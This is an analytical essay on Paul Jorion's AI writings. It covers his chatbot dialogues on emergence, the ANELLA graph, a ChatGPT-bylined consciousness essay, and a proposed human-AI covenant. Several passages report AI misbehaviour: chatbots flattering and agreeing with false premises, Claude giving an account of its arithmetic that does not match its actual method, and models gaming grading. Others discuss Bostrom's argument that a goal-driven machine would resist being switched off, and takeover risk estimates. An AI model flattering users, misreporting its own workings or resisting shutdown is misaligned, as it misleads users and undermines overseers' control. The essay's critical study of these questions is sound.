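In May 2024 Jorion published a five-part series in which Claude 3 and GPT-4 discussed emergence. In *Large Language Models (+PJ) tackle emergence !*, he explains why the subject matters: grammar, logic and the ability to put oneself in another's place had appeared in language models one after another, simply because developers made the models bigger. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a stricter idea of emergence. A new ability is not enough unless a few higher-level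 variables can also replace the detailed description of the system.

The dialogues are about the memory of ANELLA, Jorion's program from the 1980s. An ordinary semantic network has words at its points and relations on the lines between them, so a line meaning "is a" joins Rex to dog. ANELLA used the dual of this graph, with relations at the points and words on the lines. Jorion asked the two chatbots whether they would be surprised to hear that emergent phenomena appear in the change from the ordinary network to its dual, and neither was. He then asked them to explain the resulting gain in information, which he called "blatant" in the question.

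If fixed rules turn the original graph G into its dual f(G), there can't be a gain. Anyone who has G and the rules can work out the dual. In information theory,

H(f(G)) ≤ H(G),

where H is the average amount of information in bits. Claude came close to saying so. It answered that the dual does not truly add information but makes explicit what was already there. This is the best moment in the dialogues. A telephone directory sorted by number also adds nothing to the usual one, but it makes it much easier to find out who called. GPT-4 accepted the gain and offered several explanations for it. When Jorion next proposed to add new knowledge only to the dual, to avoid losing information, both chatbots began their replies with "Absolutely".

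In the last part, Jorion remarks on how counter-intuitively the dual grows. A second dog, Lassie, raises the number of "dog" lines from 2 to 4, while adding "master" raises it from 2 to 6. Claude agreed that the changes were "seemingly unpredictable" and compared them to the brain. But in the standard construction of such a dual, each "dog" line is one way of passing through the word, from a link that leads in to a link that leads out, so their number is

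links in × links out.

If "dog" starts with one link in and two out, it has 1 × 2 = 2 lines. Adding "Lassie" gives it a second link in, which makes 2 × 2 = 4. Adding "master" to the original links instead gives it one more each way, since a dog has a master and a master has a dog, which makes 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplication is enough to get Jorion's figures, but neither chatbot tried it.

### Why the chatbots agreed

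Developers tune chatbots on human ratings. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on such ratings rewards sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

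In *BrokenMath*, a test closer to Jorion's case, Ivo Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered competition problems to make their statements false, then asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Claude 3 was two years older than the best models of 2026, and Jorion never asked it for a proof, so its agreement was very weak evidence.

Readers also see only the conversations that Jorion chooses to publish. After some readers complained about the P versus NP series, he held back the rest of it.

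The method works better when Jorion asks for objections. In July 2025, he had OpenAI's o3 predict how François Chollet, an AI researcher known for a test of abstract reasoning, would criticise the manuscript of *Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* (Jorion 2025, in *AI*). According to the output, Chollet would find it premature to say that AI has surpassed human intelligence, because he measures intelligence by how well a system copes with new tasks for a given amount of experience. This is a serious objection to Jorion's whole thesis, although the output played it down by describing the criticisms as mostly "directional adjustments". Chollet took no part, but a reader could check the objection against his published work.

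### A chatbot's word about itself

On 7 December 2025 Jorion published an essay under the name of ChatGPT 5.1, *GENESIS suggests that I possess at least a proto-consciousness* (Jorion, 2025). GENESIS is a framework from Pribor that Jorion presents as a machine for predicting where emergence will occur. According to the essay, a system approaches consciousness under GENESIS when it maintains itself, reproduces internal patterns, adapts, and uses memory to select what works. The essay argues that ChatGPT does these things and so has at least a proto-consciousness.

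Jorion bases part of his case on the mistaken claim that each interaction adjusts the model's parameters. The parameters stay fixed while people use ChatGPT and change only when OpenAI trains the model further. During a conversation, the model just has more text to process.

Jorion insists that the ideas were ChatGPT's own, but he supplied the title and the byline. ChatGPT offered four tones, from "sober and functional" to "media event", and chose a sober one when Jorion left the decision to it. The essay says "I do not feel", so it does not claim consciousness in the sense that de Brabandere denied.

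Chatbots describe themselves differently in different conversations. In a discussion about why chatbots make things up, ChatGPT 4o told Jorion that it had no stable model of itself. The later ChatGPT 5.1 claimed a "rudimentary operational self-model" in a discussion about GENESIS. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who doubts that language models feel anything, gets different answers. In *Doing and Feeling*, what appears to be a chatbot's reply attributes such self-reports to statistical exposure to words. In *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, Harnad tells ChatGPT not to agree or flatter, and points out that it has only human talk about consciousness to draw on. A model trained on so much of this talk can write convincingly for either side.

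Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study that compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own working with what happened inside it. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and its explanation did not match the method it had used.

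Chatbots' self-reports can sometimes be informative. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) planted the internal pattern for a concept in Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when nothing had been planted. This is evidence that the model has some access to its own states, but at that rate its self-reports are not reliable.

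Jorion read the Anthropic study as a warning against treating models as people. In *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs*, which draws on a conversation with ChatGPT, he says that Claude "does not calculate" but predicts, and that it does not plan its rhymes. Both points go too far. Claude combines two paths to get the right sum, which is an unfamiliar way to calculate but still a calculation. Anthropic found the pattern for "rabbit" active before Claude began the line that would end in that word. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

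Jorion concludes that models think by means similar to ours, since both use neural networks, and that science should describe both without the vocabulary of everyday psychology. This position is coherent, but it gives him a reason to distrust an essay in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness.

### Results that others can check

In March 2026, Guninski (2026) shared a report that Claude had found a construction for a graph problem that had defeated the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth then proved that the construction worked. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks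 every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported further computer checks that confirmed it. The checks did not depend on Claude's opinion of the proof, so a flattering mistake would have failed them.

This settles the claim about reasoning, at least for the models of 2026, and weakens one objection to Jorion's view. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo argues in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations* that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, but models now write them routinely. He also holds that every new proof requires new concepts rooted in human history. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how they divided the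 work. Alpöge guided the approach, so people did contribute, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Longo's broader objection is about meaning. The patterns in a model's output are new and unpredictable, but so are the shapes of hurricanes, which we don't call creative. Longo argues that the words make sense to us because people wrote the training text, and people's words get their meaning from living in a body that moves and takes risks. Jorion partly agrees, writing in the emergence series that language must be tied to reality in places, because we can describe objects falling upwards even though they don't. A language model gets most of its connection to reality second-hand, from people's descriptions. That is enough for it to do a great deal of correct work, but whether it is enough for understanding depends on how we define the word.

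A correct proof would look the same whether or not Claude felt anything while writing it, so the claim that Claude is conscious needs a separate argument. Jorion gives one below the L'Écho interview, in reply to a reader who supports the theory of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Edelman distinguished primary consciousness, which we share with other animals, from higher-order consciousness, which came with language. The reader expected a machine to need primary consciousness first. Jorion replied that language models "went straight to higher order consciousness", and that consciousness need not always develop in the order it did in evolution.

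Jorion is right that evolution's order is not a law, but the reply assumes that the models are conscious, which was the point in dispute. For Edelman, higher-order consciousness includes being aware that one is conscious, so it is hard to see what a model without primary consciousness would be aware of. Lewis-Kraus's February 2026 *New Yorker* article, *What Is Claude?*, reports that Anthropic doesn't know what Claude is either, even though its researchers can examine Claude's neurons.

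### The rival that Pribor was building

Pribor hopes to build what it calls "Self-Aware Machines", and it rejects word prediction as the way to build them. If word probabilities alone made GPT-4 conscious, machines can become self-aware without Pribor's approach, so anyone who thinks that approach is necessary has reason to doubt that GPT-4 is conscious.

Jorion argues in the emergence series that nobody knows why size makes such a difference in language models, whereas Pribor builds from the bottom up and can watch each ability emerge. That would make Pribor useful for explaining minds even if others had already built one, but it is a smaller ambition than the one Jorion described to L'Écho. Pribor also relies on its rivals' products. Jorion quotes a colleague there who had given up on Anthropic's Claude Code for really complicated programming and switched to Kimi, a Chinese language model.

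## What does Jorion think we should fear, and do?

Jorion told Ribot in an interview that people had lost control of technology, but also that there was now "immense hope". He could hold both views because, before GPT-4, he had spent years warning that environmental destruction was leading to human extinction. In *Un lobby pour La Survie de l'espèce*, Jorion (2018) asked business people whether they had considered what the end of the human race would do to their companies, and launched an international lobby for survival. That November he gave the first of six lectures in Lille on declaring a state of emergency for humanity. He eventually felt that all was lost, but when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, he thought, "the cavalry has arrived!"

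Jorion told L'Écho that global warming and the exhaustion of resources call for major technical solutions, and that AI offers them. But the one solution Jorion described there, AlphaFold's protein predictions, is mainly useful in medicine. Many technical answers to global warming, such as solar panels and heat pumps, already exist, and the harder problem has been getting people to install them fast enough. AI can't fix that just by answering questions, though it perhaps could by taking decisions out of our hands. If people were heading for extinction while in control, losing control looks less like a disaster. Jorion doesn't put it this way, but it would explain the lack of alarm.

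In May 2023 Jorion asked ChatGPT about survival. A post listed on Jorion's blog concerns the chances of three outcomes, which Jorion called Plans A, B and C: the human race survives, people colonise other planets, or a world of robots remains. In another post, ChatGPT described Plan C as a community of autonomous, self-sufficient robots by 2100. Jorion then gave an opinion of ChatGPT's views and asked what it thought of these conclusions, much as with P versus NP a year later. A post from a few weeks earlier was about choosing between the survival of intelligence and that of the human race. Plan C would save intelligence but no people, so anyone who counts it as even a partial success has less to fear from AI than someone who doesn't.

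### Vermin and paperclips

Jorion finds it curious that so many people expect a superior intelligence to begin by getting rid of us. In the *AOC* essay, he attributes this to our gloomy temperament. He says we distrust anything new, suspect that a better judge would see us as vermin, and have never got over learning that we die. He adds that we have now also learned that we are no longer the cleverest beings around. He told Ribot that the vermin argument was a way to create panic, not a serious argument.

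This may explain why some people are afraid, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since gloomy people are sometimes right. Jorion had also spent years predicting extinction from another cause, and the same explanation would count against those predictions.

The essay also dismisses as ridiculous the "tale of the paperclip", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the version Jorion quotes, a machine convinces itself that paperclips are the solution to everything and starves humanity to make them. In Bostrom's version, the machine makes paperclips because someone gave it that goal, and it pursues the goal extremely well. More materials and energy would help it, and so would preventing anyone from switching it off. The same is true of almost any goal, so a capable enough machine could come into conflict with us unless its goal took proper account of our welfare. It wouldn't need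 to dislike us or think of us as vermin, just as people have cleared much of the orangutan's forest for palm oil without having anything against orangutans.

The argument assumes a machine that pursues its goal single-mindedly, and language models are not obviously like that. Human writing has taught them much about what people want, and GPT-4 could easily have explained why nobody wants a planet of paperclips. But developers train models to produce what scores well, so a model can have learned what people want and still do something else. Nothing suggests that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were hostile to the company.

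Some of the people who built these systems have become more worried since Jorion wrote. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, was already worried in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead at 10 to 20% (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The fear is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. Jorion often cites Hinton's judgement that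 machines have overtaken us, but he told L'Écho that Hinton's fear was "a little sad and desolate".

Part of this disagreement comes from where each side starts. Let e be the risk of extinction from environmental collapse once AI is helping, and a the risk from AI itself. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − e).

Suppose that a is 20%, the top of Christiano's range, and that AI halves the environmental risk. Someone who began by thinking extinction 90% likely now has e = 45% and a total of 56%, a great improvement. Someone who began at 5% now has e = 2.5% and a total of 22%, more than four times the original risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Jorion could take AI risk seriously and still welcome GPT-4. The weak point is Jorion's initial despair, since climate scientists mostly warn of enormous harm, not extinction.

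### The Prince and the honest man

The *AOC* essay is mostly about a different danger, that those who know about the singularity will hide it from everyone else. Jorion contrasts Machiavelli's Prince with the honest man (*honnête homme*, an old French ideal of a cultivated and decent person). The Prince rules by control and keeps the news secret on the grounds that people would panic, while the honest man draws his power from openness and wants everyone to know.

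Jorion applies this contrast to OpenAI in November 2023, on the theory that the board was hiding the singularity. In his reading, the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Altman, are the Prince, Altman is the honest man, and the employees who threatened to resign are the people. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available and has funded a lot of work on AI risk.

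Jorion assigns the parts by asking who raised the risk of panic and who played it down. But by his own account, the directors were worried about what AI might do to humanity, not about panic. Someone who wants to keep the public calm has little reason to warn of a catastrophe. The directors' stated complaint was that Altman lacked candour, which Sutskever's later testimony supported, so if transparency is the test, they have a better claim to be the honest men. As for the people, OpenAI's employees had shares in the company, so they had a more direct interest in Altman's return than the public did.

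GPT-4 wrote much of the essay's reasoning about policy. Jorion introduced it as the party at the origin of the singularity and asked it how the Prince should behave. GPT-4 wrote that Machiavelli might advise the Prince to give up secrecy if disclosure made him look more legitimate. The honest man it described wants public debate, democratic oversight, education, audits and redress for people whom AI has harmed. Jorion then asked what someone like Paul Jorion could add, and GPT-4 answered that Jorion "could" stress openness, regulation and sharing the benefits. Jorion did not dispute this description and added their own proposal for a tax.

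GPT-4's recommendations are sensible, but they could apply to any powerful technology. They also fit badly with the claim that people have lost control, because democratic oversight only works if a government can stop or redirect a developer. Jorion recognizes this difficulty and describes regulation as a "pathetic confrontation" between slow legislation and explosive change, but he does not suggest how legislators might catch up.

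### Taxing the machines

Jorion first proposed his "Sismondi tax" in 2012. It is named after Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi (1773–1842), a Swiss economist who suggested that a worker replaced by a machine should receive an income for life out of the wealth it creates. Jorion's tax would take part of that wealth but use it to make essentials such as housing, food and local transport free for everyone. He sees this as a step towards a world without money. Jorion told L'Écho that intellectual and creative workers are now most at risk, and mentioned an advertising executive who felt that his job had vanished when he saw Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

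Jorion prefers free essentials to a universal income partly because a British study, which the interview doesn't name, found that they would cost a third as much. Whether this is right depends on what the state provides and to whom. Suppose a universal income pays each person y, and free essentials cost the state c for each person who uses them. If a share u of the population does so, then

cost of essentials / cost of income = uc/y.

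This comes to one third if, say, the essentials cost two thirds as much as the income and half the population uses them. If everyone used them and they cost as much as the income, there would be no saving. University College London's Institute for Global Prosperity published the best-known British estimate in 2017. It put the cost of universal basic services at about £42 billion a year, but included free housing and meals only for people in need. Jorion wants both for everyone, which would cost far more.

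Jorion did not give *AOC* or L'Écho a tax rate or a way to measure the wealth a machine creates. That wealth is easier to measure for a loom than for a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a contract. A tax on AI developers' profits would have brought in little at first, since OpenAI lost over $10 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to *AI 141 Give Us the Money*. Governments would have to tax the businesses that use AI and work out how much of their income it had produced. Still, the tax makes sense whenever machines move income from workers to owners, and people can support it without believing in the singularity.

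Jorion also worries about schools and armies but offers less of a plan for them. Jorion told Ribot that knowledge is now more available to everyone than ever before, which calls marks and the whole meritocratic culture into question. But marks also measure what students can do with knowledge, and an exam without phones can still test that. The military problem is harder. Jorion wants a strict ethical framework for AI, but says that the armed forces are at the forefront and that their ethics are "particular", because they know some other countries won't bother with ethics. Vinge made the same argument about competition, and it is a good reason to doubt that the framework will hold. It is also a reason to be less reassured by the idea of AI as the cavalry, since rival armies are trying to control it.

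### From control to a covenant

Jorion's later writings focus more on how people and machines could live together than on what governments should do. In *Decentring and refocusing the definition of "us"* (October 2024), he asked whom we should protect as a last resort. The series that followed, *A New "Us" for New Times*, goes from the Bible through Linnaeus, who classified people with the apes in 1735, to Darwin, Freud and language models. In *Updating the "us" within a technological context*, Jorion concludes that people and intelligent machines now belong to one family with similar brain architectures.

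Linnaeus grouped humans with apes nearly three centuries ago, but this kinship has done little to protect the other great apes, all of which are endangered. If machines are now our more intelligent relatives, we are in the same position relative to them as the other apes are to us.

In June 2025 Jorion compared this view of kinship with Hinton's warning that machines might evolve on their own paths and leave us behind. Jorion holds that language models and the human psyche work in the same way, by gradient descent, which means moving downhill in small steps:

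x → x − η∇E(x)

Here E is the height of the landscape at x, ∇E points uphill, and η sets the length of the step. OpenAI's model o3 wrote the verdict that both were right, calling language models "close cousins at the algorithmic level and distant aliens at the ecological level". Even the algorithmic similarity is doubtful. When developers train a language model, x is its parameters and E is its prediction error, so the process is learning. In Jorion's theory of the mind, x is more like the present state of a person's thoughts and the landscape is made of emotional values, so the process is thinking. Even if the mechanism were the same, we still couldn't infer from it whether machines will treat us well, since human beings all have the same kind of brain and still fight wars.

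Jorion proposes a covenant with AI, the subject of his book *Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* (Jorion, 2026), which Palgrave Macmillan announced for August 2026. *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* argues that we can't expect to supervise systems more intelligent than ourselves, so our survival will depend on a relationship of trust with them. Jorion thinks the danger is now that AI "may simply decide that humanity is no longer worth talking to", rather than that it will destroy us. Machines may find it more efficient to talk to one another and come to regard us as negligible. Jorion adds that the chatbots readily acknowledged this when asked, but this is weak evidence because chatbots readily agree with people.

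This is closer to the paperclip story than Jorion's earlier dismissal of it suggests. Bostrom's machine also treats people as negligible, and they die because it needs the same resources, so being ignored is safe only if the machines have no use for anything we depend on.

The covenant would require both sides to go on understanding each other. Jorion therefore recommends designing systems that people can still follow even when the systems reason far better than we do, which was already the aim of ANELLA. It would also require machines to have a lasting reason to be kind to us, and this is much harder to arrange. Ordinary agreements last partly because both sides lose something by breaking them. Suppose each year of keeping the agreement is worth R to a machine, breaking it brings a larger amount T once, and every year after that is worth P. If the machine values next year at δ times as much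 as this one, with δ between 0 and 1, keeping the agreement pays when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If people can leave the machine much worse off after a breach, P is low and the condition is easy to meet. But if the machine is so far ahead of us that it loses nothing when we stop cooperating, P equals R, the right-hand side is 1, and no value of δ is high enough. Jorion likewise reads history as showing that relations between unequal powers have rarely been stable while one side clearly dominated.

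So the covenant has to depend on goodwill. In *AIs and humans*, Jorion calls this goodwill *philia*, the Greek word for friendship, and says the question is why AIs would wish to care for us. The publisher's description of the book calls the move from control to care "a structural necessity", because intelligence arises between minds rather than inside them. But machines could have that kind of relationship with one another, which is what Jorion fears.

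Jorion borrows a better model from Hinton, who says the only clear case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. Mothers care for their babies because evolution gave them a strong disposition to do so, not because the babies negotiated it. In August 2025 Hinton suggested that developers try to build something similar into AI. This is a task for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems aims that are good for people, so the covenant depends on the technical work that Jorion hoped it would replace.

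Jorion's argument in these writings hardly depends on his claim about March 2023. *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* mentions neither the date nor the singularity, and says only that human intelligence "may already" have lost first place. In *Updating the "us" within a technological context*, AI has yet to produce its own next version, although Jorion had told L'Écho that GPT-4's release began an era of machines that program themselves. The case for a covenant would be the same whether AI overtook human intelligence in 2023, 2026 or 2035. It would be stronger if Jorion had been wrong to tell Ribot that we had lost control, because people can train machines to care about us only while they still control the training.
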